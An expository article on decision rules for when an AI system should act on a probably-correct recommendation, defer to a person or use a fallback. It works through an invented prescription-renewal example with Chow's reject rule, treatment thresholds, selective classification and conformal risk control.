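# When to act on an AI recommendation that is probably right: deferral and safe fallback

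## The choice between acting, deferring and falling back

An artificial intelligence (AI) system often produces a recommendation that is likely, but not certain, to be correct. The people who deploy such a system have to decide beforehand whether it will act on the recommendation, defer by passing the case to another decision-maker (usually a person), or fall back on an action they chose in advance because they think it safer. Doctors, engineers and AI researchers have all proposed rules for making this choice, and the rules conflict.

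In an invented example, a patient asks to renew a prescription for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. An AI system checks pharmacy dispensing records, questions the patient and recommends a 90-day renewal. Its confidence, or its own estimate of the probability that the recommendation is correct, is 94%. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a real state pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. The system in this example could renew the prescription, send the request to a physician, or authorise a short bridging supply, say 14 days of tablets, and tell the patient to see someone before it runs out.

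| Option | If renewal is right | If renewal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Renew for 90 days | The patient stays on treatment, with no delay | The patient may take an unsuitable drug for up to 90 days |
| Send to a physician | The patient waits, perhaps without tablets, and the physician loses a few minutes | The physician may catch the error, or may approve it too |
| Supply 14 days of tablets | The patient makes a second trip, and someone has to decide again | The patient takes the unsuitable drug for two weeks |

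A routine renewal can be wrong because the dispensing record is incomplete. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the record may omit: recent kidney tests, blood pressure that has dropped too low on the present dose, a new pregnancy, or a doctor's decision to stop a drug that still looks active. Each of these matters with lisinopril. The drug's US label, FDA's *Zestril (lisinopril) tablets, for oral use*, lists acute kidney failure, high potassium and excessive falls in blood pressure among the dangers, and its most prominent warning is that the drug can injure or kill a developing fetus. But simply refusing doubtful requests also carries a risk, because lowering blood pressure reduces the risk of strokes and heart attacks, according to the same label.

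The physician option in the table is also less safe than it looks. According to the Utah memorandum, covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue, with limited review of recent tests. The Office was arguing against a strict records requirement for the pilot when it made this point, and it concedes that precise national data are scarce. The bridging supply has a precedent in Utah, where a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation if the patient is already using a non-controlled drug that the pharmacy has on file. The refill may be for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

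### What 94% means

One renewal cannot show whether a confidence of 94% was accurate. Suppose the system gives that score to 200 requests and physicians later review them all. If 188 renewals (94%) prove right, the system's confidence matches its accuracy, and it is well calibrated at that level. If only 170 (85%) prove right, the system is overconfident, and 30 patients received a wrong renewal rather than the 12 expected from the scores.

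A score can be well calibrated for a whole group and still be wrong for part of it. The 188 correct renewals might be 99 out of 100 for patients with a recent blood test and 89 out of 100 for patients without one. The score of 94% would then be accurate on average but too high for the patients without a recent test.

Most rules let the system decide alone only above some threshold, the level of confidence or risk at which the rule switches options. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive in a month, and the system decides 700 itself and sends 300 to physicians. Its coverage, the share of cases it decides without deferring or falling back, is 70%. If 14 of its 700 decisions are wrong, its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it decides itself, is 2%. With a stricter threshold, the system might decide only 400 requests and get 4 wrong. That would lower its selective risk to 1% but leave physicians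 with 600 requests to read.

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard notation. A predictor $f$ comes with a selection function $s$, which equals 1 when the system accepts a case $X$ and 0 when it declines. Then

$$\text{coverage} = P[s(X)=1], \qquad \text{risk} = E[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid s(X)=1],$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong one. With a loss of 1 for every error and 0 otherwise, the risk is simply the error rate. The condition after the bar restricts it to accepted cases, so any mistakes that physicians make on the other 300 requests do not enter the figure at all.

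All these numbers come from past cases, and new ones may differ. Suppose that in testing, 6 of every 100 renewals scored at 94% were wrong, one of them because the patient's kidneys had deteriorated since the last blood test. The company then opens the service to a clinic where such deterioration is ten times as common. Now about 15 in every 100 are wrong, 10 because of kidney deterioration and 5 for other reasons, but the system still reports 94% because it uses only dispensing records. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those its developers trained or tested it on.

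*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for a system to decline a case: mistakes are more likely (ambiguity rejection), or the case looks unlike its training data (novelty rejection). Novelty rejection is the natural defence against distribution shift, but it would do little at the kidney clinic, where the requests look ordinary and the difference is in a blood test that the system does not receive.

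### Two kinds of error

If a recommendation to renew counts as a positive, a false positive is a renewal that the patient should not have had, and a false negative is a refusal where renewal was right. The names swap for a system that looks for unsafe prescriptions, so they mean little until someone has defined a positive. If 900 of 1,000 requests deserve renewal, and the system recommends renewing 870 of those and 40 of the other 100, it produces 40 false positives and 30 false negatives. Its accuracy is 93%, but accuracy gives the two kinds of error equal weight.

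A false positive and a mistaken refusal are seldom equally harmful, and which one is worse can change with the drug. A false positive on lisinopril may harm a fetus. With metoprolol, a blood-pressure drug that slows the heart, a refusal may be worse. FDA's *Lopressor (metoprolol tartrate) tablets, for oral use* reports that abruptly stopping drugs of this kind has worsened angina, the chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, and has in some cases led to heart attacks. It advises reducing the dose over one to two weeks. The advice against stopping suddenly also applies to patients who take metoprolol only for high blood pressure, because heart disease is common and may have gone unrecognised. A system that refuses whenever it is in doubt would therefore put these patients at risk.

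### Three ways of not acting on a recommendation

Deferral passes the decision to a physician, who can examine the patient, order a test and perhaps find out something the system could not. A fallback such as the 14-day supply is the same for every patient who gets it. No one new judges the case, so whoever chose the fallback had to consider in advance whether it was safe for patients in general. In abstention the system gives no recommendation, whatever happens to the case next. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with Doctronic includes both deferral and abstention. Clinically complex requests go to a licensed physician, while a patient whose prescription details the system cannot determine gets a message that it is unable to help, with an email address for technical support.

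Deferral and fallback can be combined. A patient with three tablets left gains little from a place in a physician's queue alone, but adding a 14-day supply of tablets may work quite well, since it gives the patient time to wait for the physician's decision.

Authors use these terms differently. *AgentAbstain* (2026) sets criteria for judging whether an AI agent, a program that independently carries out actions such as deleting files or sending messages, has properly held back. It counts an agent as abstaining when it asks for confirmation before a risky step or asks the user which of two meanings an instruction had. Both are closer to deferral because they leave the decision to the user.

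A system can also look for more information before it chooses. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and programs that operate computers, frames the choice as one between acting, observing further and asking for help. Observing further is worthwhile when it is likely to change the decision. The renewal system could ask whether the patient might be pregnant, or request a recent kidney test. It would then choose among the same options, with more or less confidence.

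### Equal confidence and unequal errors

The decision to renew depends on more than whether renewal is probably correct, because some wrong renewals do more harm than others. For example, if two requests both have a 94% confidence score and the scores are well calibrated, 6 in 100 renewals like each of them are wrong.

The first request comes from a 68-year-old man with heart disease who takes metoprolol. A mistaken renewal would usually mean some weeks of tiredness or dizziness. The FDA label describes most of the drug's adverse effects in patients with high blood pressure or angina as mild and transient, and a doctor can lower the dose at the next visit. Leaving him without tablets could bring on a heart attack, so the system should probably renew the prescription.

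The second request comes from a 31-year-old woman who takes lisinopril and has not answered the question about pregnancy. RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026), a drug repackager's label, still carries the fetal warning. One sign of harm is a shortage of fluid around the fetus, but according to PDR, a drug reference for prescribers, it may not appear until the injury is irreversible, so nobody can count on noticing the error in time to correct it. Her request should go to a physician quickly. The bridging supply is a poor choice for her because it would give her 14 more days of lisinopril.

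Both cases have the same confidence and the same expected number of errors. They differ in whether anyone can repair a mistake and in what would happen to the patient while the system held back.

Reversibility is hard to judge because undoing an action may leave its effects in place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) separates effects that are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible, and argues for describing an undo by its consequences. For example, cancelling an agent's command does not remove data the agent has already copied. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into five reversibility classes, adds that recovery can itself cause damage. Restoring a file from a saved copy, for instance, may erase a colleague's later edits. Reversibility can also change over time. A pharmacist can cancel a prescription before it has any effect if the patient has not yet collected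 the tablets. After a month of use, cancelling it stops further exposure but does not undo the effects of the tablets already taken.

When a system takes many steps in a row, one irreversible step also limits the corrections possible later. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) therefore measures the harm of a wrong action by everything the action sets in motion. An unverified assumption at step two can become the basis for steps three, four and five.

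Some rules for agents build this in directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent escalate, its word for deferring to a person, under this condition:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance of success, $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ the confidence threshold, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$ a list of irreversible actions and $B_{\text{auto}}$ a spending limit. The sign $\lor$ means "or", so any one condition is enough, and an agent that is 99.9% sure must still ask before it deletes a file. The rule covers irreversible actions but not irreversible harm from delay. That hardly matters when an agent is tidying a folder, but the man on metoprolol could come to lasting harm while his request waits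 for approval.

### Five views and four questions

There are five main views of how to choose the rule. The first assigns a loss to each kind of error and to caution, and lets the system act when the expected loss from error is smaller than the loss from caution. The second limits how often automated decisions may be wrong, perhaps to 1 renewal in 100, and automates as many cases as that limit allows. The third sends each case to the judge more likely to be right about it, so 94% can be called high or low only against an estimate of how often the physician would be right. The fourth, from control engineering, uses a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in operation and switches to a verified fallback when the system nears a danger limit, however confident the AI may be. The fifth allows for the possibility that the system has misunderstood its goal or does not know all the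 dangers. It has the system hand control to a mentor (a person or a policy already known to be safe), even where the system's own best estimate favours acting.

These views part on four questions.

The first question is whether the decision can be based on confidence scores. Weighing the consequences of possible errors case by case requires a probability that is reliable for the individual patient, whereas a runtime monitor can work without the score.

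The fallback must also be safer than the recommendation for switching to it to make sense. For a patient on metoprolol, "issue nothing" would not be safer.

When the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, the overall error rate also depends on how well people do. A limit on automated errors covers only the AI's share. The physicians who receive the remaining 300 requests may do better because they have more time for each one, or worse because all their cases are hard.

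The last question is who sets the threshold, and what track record a system needs before anyone lets it decide more cases alone. A wrong renewal would harm a patient, a physician, a company and a state regulator in different ways, and they may well not agree that 94% is enough.

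## Acting when the expected cost of error is below the cost of caution

On the decision-theoretic view, the designer of the renewal system should assign a cost to each possible outcome, weight it by the outcome's probability, and have the system choose the option with the lowest expected cost. These costs include everything that matters about a request. An irreversible action has a very high cost of error, and irreversible harm from delay adds to the cost of caution in the same way, so the system doesn't need the separate list of irreversible actions that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires.

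If the costs and probabilities are right, no other rule can do better on average than this one. It picks the option with the lowest expected cost for every request. Any rule that chooses differently must pick an option with a higher one for some requests, so its total expected cost is higher.

### Chow's reject rule

The rule has an early source in the work of Chow (1957), an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who wanted a machine to read characters printed on cheques and other business documents, and to reject a character when the signal was too ambiguous. He gave weights, which could be in dollars or any other unit of loss, to errors, rejections and correct readings. Some errors weigh more than others. For example, Chow remarks that mistaking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than mistaking it for a nine (reprinted in Agrawala, 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*).

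In the simplest version all errors cost the same. Let $w_c$ be the cost of a correct decision, $w_e$ the cost of an error and $w_r$ the cost of a rejection, and let $p$ be the probability of the most likely answer. Deciding costs $p\,w_c + (1-p)\,w_e$ on average, and rejecting costs $w_r$. Deciding is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)(w_e - w_c) < w_r - w_c,$$

which is the same as

$$p > 1 - t, \qquad t = \frac{w_r - w_c}{w_e - w_c}.$$

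*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the ratio $t$, the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. This is the highest probability of error worth accepting. Suppose a misread digit costs a bank \$20 to trace and correct, a clerk can read a rejected cheque for 40 cents, and a correct reading costs nothing. Then $t$ is 0.02, and the bank should accept the machine's reading only when it is more than 98% likely to be correct.

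When there are two possible answers, the rule rejects a middle range of probabilities, meaning the system declines to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects. It only needs to know which range the probability falls in, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. If a rejection cost more than half as much as an error, the system would always answer, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

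*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. Suppose a company lowers $t$, the highest chance of error it accepts, from 0.06 to 0.05, and the system rejects another 40 requests in every 1,000. Each of those requests had a 5% to 6% chance of being answered wrongly, so the change removes between 2.0 and 2.4 errors. Adding up such steps gives the total number of errors without checking any answers, but only if the probabilities are accurate.

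The cost of rejection can also differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as $c(x)$, a function of the case $x$, and the threshold then becomes $1 - c(x)$ for an error cost of 1. The two patients with 94% confidence scores can therefore have different thresholds. Suppose that for the man on metoprolol, a wrong renewal costs 50 and holding back costs 15, mostly because he might run out of tablets. The system should renew above 70%, so it should renew his prescription. For the woman who might be pregnant, a wrong renewal might cost 1,000 and a prompt referral 10. The system should then renew only above 99%, so it should refer her to a physician.

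Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) argued that a system with inaccurate probabilities does better with a separate threshold for each answer. For example, a crop classifier that tends to be overconfident about potatoes and underconfident about carrots should have a higher threshold for potatoes. They tested this with two classifiers that identified five kinds of land cover in optical and radar images of farmland near the English village of Feltwell. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at every rejection rate they compared, up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds using the same test data they used to measure accuracy, which favours a rule with five adjustable thresholds over a rule with one.

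### Treating a disease that the patient probably does not have

The simplest version of Chow's rule treats all errors as equally bad, so the system either gives the most likely answer or gives none. When some errors are worse than others, the best action may be the one that suits an unlikely answer. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked this out for medical treatment in 1975.

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has a disease, $B$ the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and $H$ the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment does more good than harm on average when $pB > (1-p)H$, or

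$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If treating an infected patient brings 9 units of benefit ($B = 9$) and treating an uninfected one does 1 unit of harm ($H = 1$), treatment is worthwhile when the probability of infection is above 10%. For 100 patients who each have a 15% chance of a serious infection, treating them all brings 15 × 9 = 135 units of benefit and 85 × 1 = 85 units of harm, a net benefit of 50 units. An AI system that acted on each patient's most likely diagnosis, "no infection", would be right 85% of the time but would leave 15 infected patients untreated.

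The decision to act should therefore depend on confidence that the action is right. Treatment can be the right recommendation for all 100 patients, given what anyone knows at the time, even though 85 turn out not to need it. Anyone who sets a rule such as "act only above 90% confidence" has to say whether the 90% refers to the diagnosis or the treatment.

### Two thresholds with a test between them

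In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first. Suppose a test detects a fraction $s$ of the patients who have the disease, gives a false alarm for a fraction $f$ of those who do not, and itself costs $C$ in risk and discomfort. The doctor treats everyone who tests positive. Measured against doing nothing, the average gain from each policy is:

| Policy | Average gain per patient |
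|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0$ |
| Treat without testing | $pB - (1-p)H$ |
| Test, then treat the positives | $p\,s\,B - (1-p)\,f\,H - C$ |

Testing beats doing nothing when

$$p > \frac{fH + C}{sB + fH},$$

and beats immediate treatment when

$$p < \frac{(1-f)H - C}{(1-s)B + (1-f)H}.$$

With the same $B$ and $H$, a test that detects 90% of cases, raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients and costs 0.1 is worth doing when the probability of infection is between 2.4% and 44%. Below that range, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above it, the doctor should treat without testing, because the test would miss too many sick patients. The patients with a 15% chance of infection should now be tested.

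The more a test costs, the narrower the range in which it is worth doing. At a cost of 0.5, that range is 7% to 22%, and at 0.72 the two thresholds meet at 10%, the old treatment threshold. Above that cost, nobody should have the test. Likewise, an AI system should ask another question or order a kidney test only if the improvement in its decisions is worth more than the cost of doing so.

### A renewal threshold with a fallible physician

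A physician's review resembles a test, because it costs something and can be wrong. Suppose an undetected error costs $L = 100$, a review costs $c = 5$, and the physician is right with probability $q$. If the system's confidence is $p$, renewing costs $(1-p)L$ on average and sending the request to the physician costs $c + (1-q)L$. Renewing is cheaper when

$$p > q - \frac{c}{L}.$$

A perfect physician, with $q = 1$, brings back Chow's rule and a threshold of 0.95. If the physician is right 97% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.92. If the wait also does the patient harm worth 4, the full cost of deferral is 9 and the threshold falls to 0.88. This is enough to reverse the decision on a request with 94% confidence:

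| Physician | Threshold | Cost of renewing at 94% | Cost of sending to the physician | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.95 | 6 | 5 | Send |
| Right 97% of the time | 0.92 | 6 | 8 | Renew |
| Right 97% of the time, with harm from delay | 0.88 | 6 | 12 | Renew |

Under the formula, higher stakes justify checking more decisions, but not all of them. As $L$ rises, $c/L$ shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards $q$ but never passes it. If the physician is right 97% of the time and delay does no harm, the threshold is 0.965 at $L = 1{,}000$ and 0.9695 at $L = 10{,}000$. If the system is 98% likely to be right about a request and the physician 97%, a review adds cost and errors, and higher stakes make those errors worse.

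This result assumes that $q$ is the physician's accuracy on this kind of request and that both parties' errors are equally harmful. The physician's accuracy may be well below average on these requests if the system refers only the hard ones. A physician who sometimes approves a slightly wrong dose, but never misses a pregnancy, makes milder errors than the system does. If the physician's errors cost 40 each and the system's cost 100, the threshold rises to about 0.94. If both costs grow in proportion, it can rise to almost 0.99, which is above $q$.

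If the fallback were completely safe, its cost $c$ would not depend on $L$. The threshold for acting would then be $1 - c/L$, which approaches 100% as the stakes rise. For $L = 10{,}000$ and $c = 5$, the system should act only above 99.95%.

### An agent that can hand over partway through

The renewal system decides once, but an AI agent may detect halfway through a task that its work is going wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends the cost rule to this situation under the name Bayesian self-escalation. A small "junior" language model writes an answer in $T$ steps. At each step $t$, a separate statistical method estimates the probability $B_t$ that the finished answer will be correct, using signals such as how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. The junior model can continue or hand the task to a larger "senior" model, which is right with probability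 $q$.

Handing over costs $\gamma$, each further step by the junior costs $\kappa$, and a wrong final answer costs $L$. Handing over now costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$ and finishing the job costs $(T-t)\kappa + (1-B_t)L$, so the agent should hand over when

$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

At the last step, this is the prescription formula with different variable names. The extra term raises the threshold early on, when the junior still has most of its work left to do.

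But the formula leaves out what the agent may learn by waiting. One more step adds little to the total cost and may show that the answer is coming out well, much as a cheap test can be worth doing before treatment. Shaikh therefore also computes thresholds by working backwards from the last step, including the value of future evidence at each step. He compared the policies in a simulation with 40 steps, a junior that is right 60% of the time, a senior that is right 90% of the time, and costs of $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.15$ and $\kappa = 0.002$. The last column below adds the cost of wrong answers to his figures for computing costs.

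| Policy | Accuracy | Share handed over | Computing cost | Total cost with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior only | 60.1% | 0% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Senior only | 90.1% | 100% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Simple formula above | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Thresholds that count future evidence | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The simple formula starts with a threshold of 0.828. Since the junior's initial chance of success is 0.60, the formula hands over 62% of tasks after a single step, when little is known about them. The better policy starts with a threshold of about 0.02 and stays below 0.1 until the last step, when it jumps to 0.75.

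These numbers make the method look slightly better than it is. The simulated senior is just as good on hard tasks as on easy ones, so a mixture of the two models can beat the senior alone, and Shaikh says readers should give that result no weight. A simpler rule, which hands over as soon as one signal crosses a fixed threshold, did almost as well after he tuned it, with a total cost of 0.161.

Shaikh also tested real models on 257 short programming tasks, with a small Qwen coding model as junior and a larger one as senior. Alone, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%. When the junior handed over as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 0.5, it passed 37% of the tasks to the senior, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Waiting until each answer was finished to decide whether to hand over took about 40% more generated text to reach similar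 accuracy.

The saving is less certain than it sounds because Shaikh counted the text each model generated, and a word from the larger model costs more to produce. He also used a fixed threshold instead of one computed from costs, so the test supports handing over early more than it supports the formula. The test does show how much $q$ can vary. The senior solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed (56%), and must have solved 154 of the 160 that the junior solved (96%). An agent that put the overall 80.9% into the formula would expect far too much help on the tasks it would fail alone.

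One of Shaikh's mathematical results supports the cost view by limiting the damage from inaccurate confidence. With the simple threshold, the system's average extra cost is at most $L$ times the average gap between its estimated and true probabilities. An estimation error matters only when it pushes a case across the threshold, and close to the threshold the two options cost nearly the same. With $L = 100$ and estimates that are off by two percentage points on average, the loss is at most 2 per request. Large errors can still reduce accuracy. When Shaikh made 30% of the junior's failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior asked for help less often.

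### Putting prices on moderation errors

The costs used so far are invented, but Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, took theirs from a business that checks online content for hate, violence and other prohibited material. A language model labels each item, and a second, simpler model estimates the chance that the label is right. If that estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to a human reviewer. The researchers calculated the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly wage, and the cost of an undetected error from the future income the company would lose when dissatisfied customers left. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error.

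The paper reported a cost of \$38 for its method on a set of English texts labelled by GPT-4o mini, compared with \$132 for the best of the simpler confidence measures. Its method also needed fewer reviews, 148 against 331.

The company would actually spend about \$123, not \$38, which is hardly less than the \$127 it would spend without reviewers. The test set had 150 wrong labels, and trusting all of them cost \$127, or about 85 cents each. A review costs 0.64 of that, or about 54 cents, so 148 reviews alone come to about \$80. The reported total is lower because the researchers add the cost of every error that reviewers miss and also subtract the cost of every error they catch, which counts each catch twice. Based on their figures, reviewers caught about 100 errors and missed about 50, and adding the cost of the missed errors to the cost of the reviews gives about \$123. The same calculation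 for the simpler measure gives about \$219.

The method was much better at choosing which labels to review, but few were worth reviewing at these costs. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, Chow's rule sends an item to a person only when its label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The models in the study were usually right, so few labels met that threshold.

The cost assigned to an error also includes only the company's losses. Harm to someone who receives a threat the system missed, or whose lawful post is removed because it was mislabeled, counts only if a customer leaves as a result. Bachar and colleagues used fixed costs but acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise.

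### When people disagree about the costs

Many people would object that nobody can say what an injury to a fetus is worth in physician's minutes, and that a rule built on such numbers only looks precise. A defender of the rule can reply that every threshold implies such a number, even if nobody has written it down. If a clinic renews only above 94% and believes its physicians are always right, it is treating an error as about 17 times as bad as a review. If it believes they are right 97% of the time, the figure is about 33.

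The defender can also use sensitivity analysis, which tests whether changing the disputed numbers changes the decision. With the 97% physician, a review cost of 5 and no harm from delay, renewing at 94% confidence is cheaper for any $L$ below about 167. A company that puts the cost of an error at 30 and a patients' group that puts it at 150 can therefore agree to renew in this case.

Suppose the estimates of $L$ for a service run from 50 to 500, which puts the threshold between 0.87 and 0.96. Everyone would agree to renew requests that score above that range and to send those below it to a physician, so they would disagree only about the requests in between. If that is 30 requests in 1,000, the company could send them all to physicians. But if most routine renewals score between 0.90 and 0.95, the disagreement covers most of the service.

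Sensitivity analysis can also show which number is worth measuring. Doubling $L$ from 100 to 200 raises the threshold from 0.92 to 0.945, while lowering the physician's accuracy from 97% to 90% moves it further, from 0.92 to 0.85. The clinic can check a sample of its physicians' decisions, and would probably learn more from that than from further discussion of $L$.

This approach works less well when the fallback is thought to be perfectly safe, because the physician's fallibility no longer caps the threshold. If a fallback costs 5 and estimates of $L$ run from 50 to 5,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.999, and the probability that the AI is right may fall within that range for nearly every request.

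A more serious weakness is that people can vary only the costs they have thought of. If nobody lists pregnancy as a danger of lisinopril, no range of values for $L$ will reveal it. The fifth view, which includes a mentor, assumes that the system does not fully know the dangers and goals. Averages also don't show who gets hurt. A rule that saves 1,000 patients a short wait and seriously injures one may have the lowest expected cost, but the injured patient can reasonably object to being harmed for the others' convenience. People can add a weight for severe harm or unfairness, but then they have to agree on the weight.

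In the 1957 paper, Chow also proposed a method that avoids having to set some of these costs. Instead of minimising expected cost, it fixes the share of characters that the machine may reject and then makes as few errors as possible on the rest. If a clinic's physicians have time for 300 requests a month, for example, it could send them the 300 least certain ones. It would not need to assign a cost to an error, as long as it was willing to treat all errors as equally bad.

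## Limiting how often automated decisions may be wrong

A company can limit how often its automated decisions may be wrong, rather than how many cases people review, as in Chow's second method. It chooses an error rate it can tolerate, say 2%, and automates as many cases as that rate allows, so nobody has to put a cost on an injury. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) preferred this approach because meaningful costs are often hard to work out. They gave the example of pricing the errors of a self-driving system that must decide when to hand control back to the driver.

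Researchers call the general problem selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the aim as a learning algorithm that takes an error rate chosen by the developer, such as 2%, and produces a system that very probably errs no more often than that while answering as many cases as possible.

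### The risk–coverage curve

Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. A plot of selective risk against coverage is a risk–coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured several points on the curve for a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They chose each threshold on about 5,000 images and tested it on about 5,000 others:

| Error limit | Share of images decided | Error rate on those images |
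|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| None | 100% | about 6.5% |

The confidence scores only have to rank the cases correctly. A system that reports 99% when it is right 94% of the time, and 90% when it is right 80% of the time, has the same curve as if it had reported 94% and 80%. Those inflated scores would lead to bad decisions under a cost rule.

A poor ranking still reduces the number of cases the system can decide. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence measures for the same network. When the network answered only the 60% of images that each measure ranked highest, its error rate was 10% with one measure and more than 20% with the other.

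Even a perfect ranking has a limit, which Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, presents as a check to make before setting any threshold. If a system would be wrong on a share $\mu$ of all cases, and the limit is $\alpha$, it must decline at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. Suppose a renewal system would get 100 of 1,000 requests wrong and the limit is 2%. It must decline at least 82 requests, and 82 is enough only if every one of them is an error. Demanding no errors at all can be worse still. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for one common family of classifiers, there are situations in which a system that must never err has to reject every case, even though a perfect classifier exists.

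### Setting the threshold with held-out cases

A threshold that just meets the limit on past cases may fail on new ones, because the company chose it to suit the past cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a procedure that allows for this:

1. Set aside $n$ cases with known correct answers that nobody used to train the system. For the renewal service, physicians might review 999 past requests.
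2. Choose a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. Here a request counts 1 if the system decides it and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. A higher threshold only takes requests away from the system, so it can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1.
3. For each threshold, add up the losses on the held-out cases, add the largest loss that one more case could bring, and divide by $n+1$.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is within the limit.

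If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on case $i$ at threshold $\lambda$, and $B$ is the largest possible loss, the chosen threshold is the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 held-out requests, a limit of 2% and $B = 1$, the number of errors plus one must be at most 20, so the system may make at most 19. In this invented example the company would choose a threshold of 0.94:

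| Threshold | Requests decided | Decided and wrong | Result of step 3 | Error rate among decided requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 300 | 5 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 0.94 | 600 | 19 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.93 | 620 | 20 | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.85 | 800 | 41 | 4.2% | 5.1% |

The procedure assumes that the held-out requests and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If someone shuffled all 1,000 requests, nothing about them would show which one was new.

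The proof starts with the threshold the company would use if it knew the correct answers to all 1,000 requests, which is the lowest one at which the system gets at most 20 of them wrong. The new request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of those errors is at most 2%. The company's real threshold is at least as high as this hypothetical one, because the company counted the new request as an error in advance. A higher threshold cannot add errors, so the 2% limit still holds.

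### Wrong among all requests or among automated ones

The 2% in this promise is a joint error rate, the share of all requests that the system both decides and gets wrong. The system decided 600 of the 999 requests and got 19 wrong, so its selective risk, the share of its decisions that are wrong, is about 3.2%. The selective risk matters more to a patient whose renewal came from the system. The joint rate is the selective risk multiplied by the coverage (the share of requests the system decides), so a system that decides few requests can meet a joint limit even if many of its decisions are wrong. If it decided only 100 requests and got 19 wrong, it would still meet the 2% limit.

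A company that says "no more than 2% of renewals will be wrong" should therefore specify whether it means 2% of all requests or 2% of those the system decides. In the example above, the second meaning is stricter. It requires a threshold of about 0.98 and halves the number of requests the system decides.

Conformal risk control doesn't directly cover the stricter meaning, because selective risk can rise as the threshold rises. Suppose a system decides 500 requests and gets 10 wrong, which is 2%. A higher threshold might remove 100 correct decisions and no errors, leaving 10 wrong out of 400, or 2.5%. *Conformal Risk Control* includes a proof that for losses that can rise in this way, the procedure can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

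*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already shown how to limit selective risk. The company assumes a threshold is unsafe and uses it only if the held-out results would be improbable under that assumption. Suppose a better renewal system decides 500 held-out requests and gets 5 wrong. Its observed error rate is 1%, but a system with a true rate of 2% would make 5 or fewer errors about 6.5% of the time. If the company accepts only a 5% chance of approving an unsafe threshold, it can't use this one. With 4 errors, the probability would be 2.8%, and the company could use the threshold.

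Testing many thresholds makes an unsafe one more likely to pass by luck. To keep the chance of approving an unsafe threshold within 5%, the company can divide that 5% among the tests. Alternatively, it can start with the strictest threshold, work downwards and stop at the first failure, using the full 5% for each test. Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier method is similar, but it uses a faster search and allows a 0.1% chance of approving an unsafe threshold.

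### Averages and individual patients

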